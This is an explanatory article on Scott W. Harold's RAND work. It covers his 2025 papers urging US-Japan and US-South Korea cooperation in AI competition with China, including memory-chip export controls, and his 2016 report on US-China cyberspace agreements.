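# Scott W. Harold on US-China competition in AI and technology

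## Who Scott W. Harold is and what the RAND work consists of

Scott W. Harold is a senior political scientist at RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization in the United States, and a professor of policy analysis at RAND's graduate school. Harold specializes in the foreign and defense policies of China, Japan, the two Koreas, Taiwan and Oceania, and is known mainly for work on East Asian security. Harold's work on artificial intelligence (AI) is recent. In October 2025 Harold published two short papers as sole author, *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) and *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (2025). In them, Harold argues that the United States should compete with China in AI by working closely with Japan and with South Korea (formally the Republic of Korea, or ROK). The AI papers are a small part of Harold's work. Harold's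 RAND profile page, *Scott W. Harold*, listed 107 items in July 2026, most of them about the region's security.

### Career

Harold studied international relations at Michigan State University and earned a doctorate in political science at Columbia University, with a dissertation on how China decided to join the World Trade Organization. Harold was a senior research analyst at the Brookings Institution from 2006 to 2008, then worked at RAND from August 2008 to March 2022. From 2015 to 2019, Harold was also associate director of RAND's Center for Asia Pacific Policy.

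From 2022 to 2024, under President Biden, Harold worked at the Defense Department as a senior advisor to the deputy assistant secretary responsible for East Asia. Harold returned to RAND in April 2024 and that year also received an International Affairs Fellowship for Japan from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. The fellowship also carries the name of Hitachi, the Japanese industrial company.

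The dissertation is most relevant to the older work. China had to accept outside rules to join the World Trade Organization in return for something it wanted, and Harold and two colleagues took up a similar question about rules for cyberspace in a 2016 report. The Defense Department post and the Japan fellowship are relevant to the AI papers, whose argument depends on what allied governments can offer and will agree to do. Harold had by then spent two years advising the office that handles East Asia, which is a good reason to take the papers' judgments about Tokyo and Seoul seriously. That experience may also incline Harold to think well of alliances as a tool, since people who work on alliances every day usually do. Harold's training and posts have all been in political science and policy, so the papers' claims on technical points, such as how far the loss of a particular component would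 slow a Chinese AI developer, are only as strong as the evidence given for them.

Harold's AI papers bring together two of his older interests: China's technology industry and the quarrel between Japan and South Korea, which has often got in the way of American plans for the region. Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank where Harold was a visiting fellow in 2019, lists on its author page, *Scott W. Harold*, a September 2020 article he wrote with Justin Hodiak on whether China could make its semiconductor industry self-reliant through chip design. Harold and Jeffrey W. Hornung argued in *The Diplomat* in 2018 that South Korea's real fight was with China, not Japan. A year later Harold urged Seoul to reconsider its withdrawal from a military intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan. He was therefore making the case for aligning Tokyo and Seoul against Beijing at least seven years before he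 applied it to AI.

### RAND and its money

RAND, short for "research and development", began in 1946 as a research project for the U.S. Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It operates four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent bodies that do research for the U.S. government and advise its leaders. RAND says in its FAQ that clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics.

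Most of RAND's money is public. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal 2025, net of subcontracts and RAND-initiated research, of which about $334 million came from U.S. federal agencies. The Air Force, the Army, the office of the defense secretary and other national security agencies supplied about $185 million, or roughly two-fifths of total revenue. Gifts are a smaller source, but RAND's audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that contributions rose from $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025.

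No client commissioned the AI papers. They came out of RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which RAND funds from its own operating income and philanthropic gifts. The work now has its own center, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes its purpose as helping decisionmakers prepare for the security consequences of artificial general intelligence. Brian A. Jackson, a RAND colleague of Harold's, lists the donors behind his 2026 paper from that center, including the philanthropic funders Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Coefficient Giving. Harold's papers may have drawn on different gifts.

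RAND states that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Nothing in the published record contradicts this, but outsiders largely have to take it on trust. Donors can still influence which subjects are studied, since a gift to a center on the geopolitics of AGI makes papers on that subject possible, whatever their conclusions.

Japan's Ministry of Defense, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation and the Korea Foundation were among the organizations that each gave or paid RAND at least $100,000 in fiscal 2025. This may be relevant to readers because the papers recommend closer work with Japan and South Korea. RAND does not connect any of this money with Harold's AI papers, and it has more than 380 funders, so it would be surprising if none were from these two close American allies.

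### Research reports and Expert Insights papers

Harold's work at RAND includes research reports and Expert Insights papers. A research report presents findings, often by a team and often for a government client, and RAND says that all its research reports go through peer review. An Expert Insights paper is usually shorter and, according to RAND, is meant to present "perspectives on timely policy issues". Both AI papers are Expert Insights papers.

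Papers in RAND's shorter format, Expert Insights, are still subject to some checks. RAND's *Research Integrity* commits the organization to quality assurance for its research products in general, and Jackson, whose paper is also in the shorter format, thanks a peer reviewer by name. In its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, last revised in 2022, RAND asks researchers to set out their assumptions, data, methods and limitations, and to weigh the full range of views on a question. RAND explicitly promises peer review for every research report, but not for every Expert Insights paper. The formats differ more in their aims, since a research report is supposed to establish something, whereas an Expert Insights paper may simply argue for a course of action. The titles of Harold's two papers state their conclusions.

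In the South Korea paper, Harold recommends that Washington and Seoul block Chinese AI firms from their markets. RAND says that it does not advocate specific policies, so this is Harold's recommendation rather than RAND's position.

### Reading the co-authored reports

Work with several authors needs the same care in the other direction. Harold, Libicki and Cevallos (2016) write as "we" throughout the summary of *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* and credit no chapter to a single author, so a reader cannot tell who proposed an idea, who doubted it, or which sentences are a compromise. Peer reviewers may also have changed the text. For many research reports a client chooses the question, but not for this one, which Harold and colleagues paid for partly with gifts and partly with independent research funds that come with RAND's contracts to run its defense research centers.

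Signing such a report means accepting its conclusions as a whole, so it is fair to attribute those conclusions to Harold. It is much harder to trace a change in Harold's own views through these reports. The 2016 report is about finding an agreement that the United States and China might both keep, while the 2025 papers are about ways to shut China out of markets and supplies. Harold may have grown more pessimistic in those nine years, but the contrast alone is weak evidence of that, because the 2025 papers have a different subject and none of the 2016 co-authors, and relations between the two countries had also changed.

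### The works in order of date

The titles and co-authors for the 2014 and 2015 reports come from *Books by Scott Warren Harold*, a library listing on The Online Books Page. It lists both reports under Harold's name, but that is not evidence that he led either team.

- **2014:** *The Effectiveness of China's Industrial Policies in Commercial Aviation Manufacturing*, with Xiao Wang, David Yang, Keith Crane, Jill E. Luoto and Samuel K. Berkowitz.
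- **2015:** *China's Incomplete Military Transformation: Assessing the Weaknesses of the People's Liberation Army (PLA)*, with (in alphabetical order) Samuel K. Berkowitz, Michael S. Chase, Tai Ming Cheung, Jeffrey Engstrom, Kristen A. Gunness and Susan Puska. The PLA is China's armed forces.
- **March 22, 2016:** *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, with Martin C. Libicki and Astrid Stuth Cevallos.
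- **2021:** co-authored work on China's attempts to influence opinion online.
- **October 6, 2025:** *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China*, by Harold alone.
- **October 21, 2025:** *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (the title continues "in Artificial Intelligence Competition with China"), by Harold alone.

Harold does not appear to have written a RAND report devoted to military AI. The South Korea paper comes nearest, but closer cooperation between the two countries on military AI is only one of its several recommendations. RAND colleagues do publish on the subject, and their work is easy to mistake for his. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which RAND released in January 2026, considers, among other things, whether AI will favor large numbers of weapons over better ones and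 hiding over finding. Its seven authors include Zachary Burdette but not Harold.

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) thank a "Scott Harold" for a comprehensive review of *Harnessed Lightning*, their well-known study of how the Chinese military is adopting AI, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They give no affiliation, but Harold has taught at Georgetown since 2006, and this is very probably the same person. The acknowledgment suggests that he knew the subject in some detail four years before the AI papers, though the study's findings are not his.

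### Terms

The *AI supply chain* consists of the materials, chipmaking machines, chips, memory, data centers and skilled people needed to build and run AI. Some of these come from very few places. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, a kind of stacked memory, and *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026) locates its production in a handful of facilities in East Asia. Harold, a specialist in the region's politics, has something to contribute on AI mainly because the governments he has studied for two decades have a say over what those facilities may sell and to whom.

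*Export controls* are the usual instrument for using that power. They are limits that a government places on selling particular goods or technologies abroad.

An *open-weight model* is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are public. If a country bars the company that made such a model from doing business there, people in that country still have the copies they already downloaded, which complicates any plan to keep Chinese AI out of a market.

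*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Some definitions are stricter. A RAND newsletter, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), requires that AGI be able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. Harold's papers come from a program with AGI in its name, but their main recommendations, on market access, supplies and security at research laboratories, would apply to the AI of 2025 even if AGI never arrives.

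## The case for competing in AI through Japan and South Korea

Harold published the Japan and South Korea papers fifteen days apart, and they make much the same argument. In RAND's summary of the Japan paper, Harold describes a race with China to "develop, deploy, and capture the gains from" AI, and counts America's network of allies as a key advantage. The aim is to keep China from dominating AI. An ally such as Japan can help because it has advanced AI, controls some inputs to the AI supply chain, can open or close its market, has a say in global norms and technical standards, and has its own ties to powerful third countries.

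Harold's aim of keeping China from dominating AI is more modest than beating it outright. *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats decisive dominance by either side as unlikely and expects an American-centered and a Chinese-centered technological system to exist side by side. If that is right, the United States might achieve Harold's aim without doing much of what he recommends, and the open question is which system other countries will use. CSIS also expects middle powers to become more important in such a world, which gives Washington a reason to court Seoul but also gives Seoul more room to bargain.

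Harold had been working toward this argument for some time. *The U.S.-Japan Alliance and Deterring Gray Zone Coercion*, by Harold, Nakagawa and colleagues, examined how the two allies could respond to Chinese pressure at sea, in cyberspace and in space that falls short of triggering a military response. *Winning the 5G Race with China* (Harold and Kamijima-Tsunoda, 2021), an article on 5G mobile networks, is closer to the later argument. It proposed that the United States and Japan shut the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE out of their markets and cut off the companies' supply of chips, talent and capital. It also proposed that the two allies build up rival suppliers and promote standards that favor them. The article already contains most of the 2025 list and explains in some detail how each part is supposed to work.

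### An ally's own AI

Harold writes that South Korea has advanced models, companies, university laboratories and experts. These could strengthen the American side through joint development and give foreign buyers who are wary of American products a non-Chinese alternative.

How much an ally adds depends on how good its AI is. In a November 2025 interview, *Allied AI Competition and Submarine Requests*, Harold discussed South Korea's aim of becoming the third-largest AI power. *Legacy or Liability?* (Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of seven American alliances for the Carnegie Endowment, ranked it seventh among AI powers. A February 2026 CSIS study, summarized in Asia Business Daily's *CSIS on South Korea's AI Strategy*, concluded that South Korea would struggle to achieve AI sovereignty alone. It would therefore need a partner, which helps Harold's case.

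But sovereignty is an awkward goal for an alliance, because a country that trains its own models on its own hardware depends less on the United States as well as on China. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls South Korea the clear leader in sovereign AI and warns that the country's ambitions may conflict with the interests of shareholders in Samsung and SK Hynix, its two big memory makers. Some Japanese money, by contrast, goes directly into American AI. According to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Will Trump’s tech policies propel U.S. success against China?*, SoftBank announced a $19 billion investment in Stargate, a project to build data centers across the United States.

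### Control of inputs, and the example of memory chips

The argument is strongest on control of inputs, because an ally can deny China something it cannot easily replace, such as high-bandwidth memory. Harold recommends that Washington and Seoul work together more closely on the supply chain while restricting or cutting off China's access to advanced inputs.

Its stacked chips are DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, placed close to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Chivvis and colleagues put South Korean firms' share of the DRAM market at 71 percent in 2023. SK Hynix alone has more than half of the market for high-bandwidth memory, according to the CSIS study, and the other two leading suppliers are Samsung and the American firm Micron.

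The United States had already restricted these sales when Harold wrote. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) explain in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that the American controls of December 2024 allow all three companies to sell China only older generations of this memory. A South Korean decision to cut China off would therefore mostly mean enforcing an existing ban. Enforcement is still needed because Chinese companies obtain the memory through foreign offices and partner firms in third countries. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules into China, where buyers remove the memory and fit it to Chinese processors. South Korean companies and customs officials are better placed than American ones to notice some of this.

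China's own supplier is CXMT, a DRAM maker with heavy state backing. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory. They expect 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. That would raise CXMT's share of the world's wafers for this memory from 1 percent in 2025 to 12 percent in 2028.

CXMT's share of wafers overstates its share of working chips, because its yields are low. It plans to start making HBM3E, a more advanced generation, even though as little as 20 percent of its output is usable, according to two people cited in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the yield at 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. If CXMT reached 12 percent of the wafers in 2028 with a yield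 of 25 percent, while its rivals all managed 70 percent, it would make about 5 percent of the world's working supply (0.12 × 0.25, against 0.88 × 0.70 for everyone else). This assumes that each wafer can hold the same amount of memory. If CXMT matched its rivals' yield, it would make 12 percent. Most of the world's supply would still come from companies that American controls bar from selling to China.

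These numbers support Harold's argument, but they also suggest that the advantage will shrink. Castro and Kim (2026), in *What China’s HBM Catch-Up Should Teach Korea*, judge that South Korea still leads, but by a narrowing margin. Experts quoted in Asia News Network's *Korea’s memory fortress under pressure as China advances* estimate that China is two to three years behind in DRAM. Chivvis and colleagues report that China has already overtaken South Korea in memory-chip technology, but this is hard to reconcile with CXMT's yields, which are newer and more direct evidence.

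The ban is probably helping China catch up faster. Wang and colleagues think Chinese AI chip designers would still choose foreign memory if they could get it, so the controls give CXMT customers it would not otherwise have. CXMT makes more money from ordinary DRAM and would have little commercial reason to move wafers to a product that is hard to make and mostly comes out defective. The forecast of 100,000 wafers assumes that Beijing will push it to do so. Defenders of the controls can answer that China wanted its own supply long before December 2024, and that even a two- or three-year delay is worthwhile while AI is advancing this fast. The value of that delay depends on how the United States uses it, so production figures cannot settle the dispute.

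The ban currently costs the sellers little. Wang and colleagues expect DRAM supply to fall short of demand in 2026 and 2027, so SK Hynix and Samsung can sell elsewhere what they do not sell to China. Both had operating margins above 70 percent in early 2026. The ban would cost them far more in a glut. Beijing could also retaliate against the firms' plants in China. Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes 15 percent of the world's NAND, the memory used for storage, and SK Hynix makes 40 percent of its DRAM in China, according to Chivvis and colleagues.

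Japan's strength is further up the supply chain. CEPA, a Washington think tank, estimates that Japan has about 30 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, through companies such as Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are also the largest makers of the silicon wafers used to make chips. Withholding tools affects what China can make several years from now, while withholding memory limits the AI chips it can finish this year. The two controls depend on each other. Wang and colleagues suspect that CXMT's yields are low partly because of limits on equipment and partly because it lacks manufacturing know-how. If Japanese toolmakers sold CXMT everything it wanted, South Korea's advantage in memory would probably disappear sooner. This is a good reason to treat the two countries together, as Harold does.

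Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, fits this part of the argument well. Japan and South Korea both signed its founding declaration, which shows that they accept the general idea of an allied supply chain, but turning away customers would be much harder for them.

### Access to the ally's market

Harold justifies the proposed ban on Chinese AI firms on grounds of national security and reciprocity. The ban would deny those firms revenue and users in two rich countries, leaving more for American and South Korean companies.

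The 5G article describes a precedent from 2019, when Japan required mobile operators that wanted 5G spectrum to manage the security risks in their supply chains. In practice the rule kept Huawei and ZTE out, though it named no Chinese company. It worked because mobile networks consist of physical equipment that somebody has to sell, install and maintain.

An open-weight model needs none of that, and Chinese developers make the best ones, so their models would stay in use after a ban on the companies. Harold's recommendation still has some merit, because a ban would reach apps, cloud services and contracts with government or business, which a company that gives away its models depends on for revenue. It would do much less to stop South Korean firms from building products on Chinese AI. To prevent that, Seoul would have to forbid them to use the models, which would be hard to enforce and would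 hurt local developers.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 do not close this gap. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft covers 23 AI technologies but exempts anything already made public through open-source releases. The draft supports Harold's premise that governments now treat AI as a source of national power, but the exemption preserves the easiest way for Chinese models to reach Japan and South Korea.

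### Norms and standards

Technical standards can determine which companies' products a buyer can use. Harold and Kamijima-Tsunoda give the example of Open RAN, a set of common interfaces that lets a mobile operator combine equipment from different makers. An operator that buys a closed system from Huawei has to keep buying from Huawei, and Open RAN would end that dependence. Harold and Kamijima-Tsunoda thought Japan would be a good advocate for Open RAN, partly because Japan does not face the distrust caused by American surveillance of allies. But equipment that supported Open RAN had less than 1 percent of the base-station market at the end of 2020.

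The equivalent in AI is less clear, since switching from one model to another is often easy already. The South Korea paper recommends coordinated diplomacy to advance AI safety standards, which could build on existing cooperation. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, notes that the United States and Japan already work together on both AI safety and export controls. But South Korea has limited weight in international bodies. Chivvis and colleagues rate it only "somewhat important" for shaping global governance, and it voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly 60 percent of the time in 2023.

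A standard that shuts out Chinese firms may help American ones, but a safety standard does more good if Chinese laboratories follow it too, since a serious accident in China could harm people elsewhere. Washington and its allies could agree on a standard first and then invite Beijing to adopt it. That would be compatible with Harold's recommendation, though it would need different diplomacy from a campaign to exclude Chinese companies. This contribution has the least evidence behind it of the five.

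### Ties to third countries

The South Korea paper names the countries where Harold thinks Seoul's relationships could help: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Japan, Taiwan and six countries in Southeast Asia. Seoul could use these relationships to win customers for allied AI and to help close the routes through which restricted memory chips reach China. Closing those routes is arguably more urgent.

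In the November 2025 interview, Harold described Japanese efforts to build models on American technology and adapt them to local needs in Southeast Asia. He presented South Korean models as a reliable alternative to Chinese technology that buyers cannot trust. Local adaptation is sensible, since a model that works well in Thai or Vietnamese has an obvious advantage over one that does not.

Buyers may care more about price than trust. Harold and Kamijima-Tsunoda acknowledged in 2021 that Chinese network equipment sold well because it was good enough and cheap, with loans from Chinese banks up to 70 percent cheaper than the alternatives. The same problem arises with AI. An April 2026 Hudson Institute memo sponsored by Google warns that China's strategy offers Southeast Asian countries immediate benefits. Google sells AI in the region, so it has an interest in that warning, but the point is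 plausible. A free Chinese model is harder to undercut than a subsidized cell tower. Allied governments would probably have to help pay for an alternative to Chinese AI. South Korea gave Asian countries $1.3 billion in bilateral aid for all purposes in 2023.

### Research security and military AI

Two of Harold's recommendations for South Korea fall partly outside the five contributions. One is to tighten security at universities and AI laboratories. South Korea does have a problem with leaks. Prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing technology to CXMT, and dozens of South Korean engineers have reportedly worked there. But these cases involve companies, so they support stricter rules for company staff more than for campuses. South Korea has already increased its penalties for technology crimes, and since 2022 its trade minister has had to approve exports of strategic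 technologies.

Security measures can also drive away useful people. In the 5G article, Harold and Kamijima-Tsunoda opposed a general ban on Chinese science students in the United States, arguing that most obey the law and stay after graduating. They preferred better monitoring and closer contact between universities and law enforcement. The same approach would suit AI laboratories, which compete for a small number of researchers, many of them Chinese.

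The other recommendation is closer cooperation on military AI. Under President Biden, the two countries set up a committee on defense science that covers autonomous systems, AI and quantum technology. Chivvis and colleagues think South Korea is very likely to cooperate in developing weapons, but they add that no American weapons system depends critically on South Korean production. Seoul's main military concern is North Korea, so it may want different systems from those Washington would choose for a conflict with China.

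### Whether the allies will go along

This case assumes that Tokyo and Seoul want to do what Washington asks. Chivvis and colleagues tested this by rating each ally on its importance to American goals and its willingness to help. They found Japan useful in all eight of their categories and willing to cooperate in several key ones, but they describe South Korea as "reluctant to use its economic and military power to counter China". They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. South Korea is rated "very likely" to help build chip supply chains outside China, which brings it investment and customers, but only "somewhat likely" to help keep advanced technology from China or to restrict investment there, both of which cost it money.

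Harold's recommendations for South Korea rely heavily on the costly kind of help. *U.S.-South Korea Relations in 2026*, from KEI, a Washington institute that specializes in Korea, predicts that Seoul will keep the American alliance as the basis of its security while resisting pressure to choose sides. It also predicts that Seoul will continue rebuilding practical cooperation with Japan, which Harold's approach requires.

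RAND's *Technology Innovation, Economic Growth, and Geopolitics Policy Options for South Korea*, which reports on a policy game about chips and electric-vehicle batteries, gives Harold's case more support. Both teams concluded that South Korea should stay close to the United States and that moving toward China was too risky, even though American policy might damage the South Korean economy. This suggests that Seoul has limited room to refuse if Washington asks it to shut Chinese firms out, though it doesn't show that Seoul is willing to do so.

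American conduct makes the request harder to grant. The Asan Institute in Seoul cites steep tariffs, demands for hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and pressure to buy American gas and weapons. *Invested Allies*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that trade tensions may limit cooperation with South Korea in chips and AI. So far the damage looks moderate. Chivvis and colleagues report that trust in the United States has fallen less in South Korea than in the other allied countries they studied.

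In the interview, Harold pointed to a sign of growing willingness, South Korea's request for conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines to track Chinese and North Korean vessels. But the submarines would also strengthen South Korea against the North, and acquiring them would not require any South Korean company to give up a Chinese customer.

In the 5G article, Harold and Kamijima-Tsunoda warned that export controls fail if a rival supplier in another allied country takes over the lost business. Their more practical answer was to let companies keep selling less advanced products to China, compensate those that had relied on the sales they gave up, and offer diplomatic help to any that Beijing punished. These terms would make the 2025 recommendations much easier for Seoul to accept, but they would cost the United States money and leave some trade with China in place.

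Washington would also have to hold its own companies to the same rules. It has since eased its restrictions on selling China the H200, an advanced AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* reports that Beijing itself then limited the chip's use, to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. A South Korean memory maker could reasonably ask why it should give up Chinese sales that Nvidia is allowed to pursue.

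## Whether the United States and China can agree on rules for cyberspace

The 2016 report *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, unlike the 2025 papers, is about bargaining directly with China. The two governments opened formal talks on cyberspace in 2013, and China broke them off in May 2014 after the United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking five American companies and a trade union. Harold and colleagues asked whether the two countries could return to talks that would produce meaningful rules, and what concessions each side might trade.

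The main American complaint was economic cyber espionage, the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to benefit a country's companies. According to the indictment, the officers took piping designs from Westinghouse, information on costs and lawsuits from the solar-panel maker SolarWorld, and emails about trade disputes from the United Steelworkers. All six victims were either doing business with Chinese firms or fighting them over trade, and the hackers took surprisingly little technology. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, put the cost of all Chinese theft of intellectual property at $300 billion a year. CSIS's estimate was about a tenth of that, and Harold and colleagues thought the true figure might be lower still.

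Harold and his colleagues' main new evidence came from interviews with more than 30 academics, think-tank analysts, military officers and officials in Beijing in May 2015. They also used Chinese writings and nine rounds of unofficial talks between CSIS and a Chinese institute. At least one of the two lead researchers had attended each round. Chinese analysts seldom depart from government policy on cyberspace, so the interviews were a good guide to the official line but a poor one to what China's leaders might concede. Most interviewees thought a deal with Washington was implausible or unnecessary, but Xi Jinping made one four months later.

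### How each government sees the problem

Harold and colleagues explain the disagreement with two simplified models of deterrence, which they call Blue and Red. In the Blue model, based on American practice, international rules resemble laws, and a state must punish violations or the rules will lose their force. In the Red model, based on Chinese practice, rules reflect the interests of the powerful states that wrote them, and a violation matters mainly if it changes the balance of power.

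After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, Washington wanted to punish Pyongyang as a warning to every other country, while Beijing saw a small incident in its complicated relationship with a difficult neighbor. The two governments probably viewed the indictment of the PLA officers just as differently. The Americans would have seen it as law enforcement, and the Chinese as an attempt to extend American power into China.

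Harold and colleagues acknowledge that neither country always follows its model. China often appeals to the UN charter, and the United States sometimes exempts itself from rules it defends. The Red model still implies that China might keep an agreement only while the pressure that produced it lasts.

### What each side wanted

Washington wanted China to stop stealing from companies and to leave American critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, alone in a crisis. It also wanted to reduce the risk that either side would misread the other's actions. It did not ask China to stop ordinary spying on governments, which the United States does too. By that standard, even the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, revealed in 2015, was arguably legitimate.

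This distinction suits the United States better than China. American agencies have little reason to steal secrets for one private company and not its competitors, whereas the Chinese state and economy are closely intertwined. International law also does not clearly separate the two kinds of spying.

Beijing's demands were much harder to identify. Many interviewees simply wanted Washington to trust China more and stop complaining. Some suggested that Washington stop funding tools for evading censorship, on which it spent only a few million dollars a year, or let Huawei and ZTE into the American market. Others wanted it to suppress websites hostile to the Communist Party, which the First Amendment forbids. Although Edward Snowden had recently revealed extensive American spying in China, the interviewees showed little interest in accepting limits on Chinese theft in exchange for limits on that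 spying. Such a trade would also have required China to admit to the theft.

Several interviewees wanted China to have more say in running the internet. Harold and colleagues did not pursue this as a bargaining chip, partly because internet governance involves many countries, while the dispute over espionage was mainly between the United States and China. They also left censorship and most national-security spying out of their proposed deal.

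### The proposed trade

Harold and colleagues saw more promise in critical infrastructure, where each country had something to protect and could offer the other the same thing. They put a three-part proposal to their interviewees:

- **No attacks.** Neither country would attack the other's critical infrastructure through cyberspace. Interviewees from every kind of institution liked this. China had just announced a similar understanding with Russia, and in July 2015 it signed a UN report calling on states to renounce such attacks.
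- **No spying on the same systems.** Spies and attackers both usually begin by planting code that contacts its owner for instructions, and a defender who finds it cannot tell which they are dealing with. Without such code already in place, an attack could take weeks, months or even years to prepare. The interviewees understood the logic but generally did not commit themselves.
- **A way to establish violations.** The two governments would agree on how to determine who had broken the rules and on what would follow.

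The third part is the hardest because it depends on attribution, which means proving to others' satisfaction who carried out a cyberattack. American investigators could often trace Chinese intrusions. China was worse at detecting American intrusions and at tracing those it did detect, and its own hackers were careless about hiding. Even a fair procedure would therefore have identified mostly Chinese culprits. China also had reason to doubt American attribution, since it lacked the same ability and the United States often kept its best evidence secret.

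A joint investigative body might help, because each government would find it harder to reject conclusions its own experts had helped reach. But the Chinese members would probably not be free to find against their government. Adding experts from other countries would reduce the influence of both sides, though China might regard the new experts as friends of the United States.

Harold and colleagues also suggested that Washington share some of its attribution methods in return for China accepting common standards of evidence and prosecuting offenders. They noted that the United States had once encouraged other countries to adopt its locks against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing the methods would probably help Chinese hackers hide, but hiding would take time and effort, and attribution had done little to stop them. The interviewees liked the idea, unsurprisingly, since it offered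 them American expertise. If China were better at attribution, it would have less excuse for doubting the evidence, but it could still refuse to admit what the evidence showed.

### A hypothetical violation

Suppose both countries have adopted all three parts, and an American electricity company finds hidden code in the network that controls its power lines. The code has been there for months and has stolen nothing. The agreement works well at first, because putting the code there is itself a violation. Investigators do not need to prove that anyone planned an attack or meant to help a Chinese company.

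Investigators trace the intrusion to a server in China. Beijing replies, correctly, that someone elsewhere could have routed it through that server. American intelligence has better evidence, but it comes from spying on Chinese networks, and the United States might lose its access by revealing it. A private security company then supplies enough evidence to persuade the joint body that the hackers were in China.

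If freelancers planted the code, Beijing can arrest them without admitting any fault of its own. The agreement has then held, because the code is gone and someone faces punishment. The agreement is weakest when the evidence points to a PLA unit, which is the case that worries Washington most. The Chinese members then have to accuse their own military, and they will probably refuse, leaving Washington with sanctions it could have imposed without any agreement. The violation would still hurt China, since other governments would have more reason to doubt its word.

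### Pressure and a quid pro quo

Harold and colleagues advised Washington to give China more to lose from economic cyber espionage, while exploring what it could offer in return. Washington could threaten sanctions or give the dispute more weight in the overall relationship. They did not systematically study a strategy of coercion alone, but warned that it could escalate the conflict and damage cooperation on problems such as climate change. Offers alone were unlikely to work, because China wanted little that Washington could give.

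This advice is sensible, but its second half gives China little incentive. The main new offer was help with attribution, and relief from sanctions matters to China only if the threat of sanctions is credible, so in practice the strategy would depend mostly on pressure.

### The Obama-Xi commitment

U.S. pressure led to an agreement with China before the report came out. In the weeks before Xi's visit in September 2015, press leaks suggested that the White House was considering sanctions on Chinese beneficiaries of cyber theft, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*. On September 25, Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. They also promised to cooperate on cybercrime investigations and set up a high-level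 dialogue. China soon reached a similar agreement with Britain, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement*.

In a postscript, Harold and colleagues admitted that the deal had surprised them. China had accepted the American distinction between commercial and security spying, apparently without a concession in return. They suggested that China might go on stealing and deny it, or that it might have given way to the threat of sanctions and to fears for the wider relationship. Stolen secrets might also have become less useful, or Beijing might have wanted more control over freelance hackers. They doubted that the promise would last without more detailed agreements, and the deal provided no joint way to check compliance.

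Early evidence on the cyber espionage deal was better than expected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that FireEye, an American security company, tracked a group of China-based hackers whose network compromises fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. But it could count only the intrusions it detected, and it noted that the remaining attacks might be more sophisticated.

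The agreement cannot explain the whole decline. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, soon after the indictments and more than a year before the agreement. Lawfare, a website on national security law, described a further rapid drop in intellectual property theft after the agreement, to almost nothing. That timing fits the view that American pressure worked, but also fits a Chinese effort to bring military hackers under control. Some experts cited in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* doubted that purely commercial spying had ever been a priority for China's central government.

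Some hacking continued. FireEye researchers told FedScoop, which covers government technology, that at least one Chinese group appeared to have broken into semiconductor makers in search of intellectual property. Carrier Management (2016), an insurance trade publication, reported that hackers had also installed back doors at two American companies that year. FireEye found no sign that they had stolen data. Both companies had government contracts, so the hackers may have been after military secrets, which the commitment allowed them to steal. The commitment was very hard to enforce because it depended on the purpose of a theft. In June 2016 an American official told Fortune (2016) that the government was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

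Harold was skeptical too. In The Cipher Brief's *Trust but Verify*, he said many observers suspected "little more than a shift in tactics that is probably temporary", and added that China might have moved on to targets in other countries. *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a 2016 Cipher Brief commentary, is probably also his, since it contains the same sentence. It recommends bringing American allies into the agreement, because China might have turned to other countries, and threatening further indictments if the theft resumed. Knake and Segal (2016), in *How the Next U.S. President Can Contain China in Cyberspace*, also wanted the next president to keep pressuring China.

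### Austin on mutual dependence

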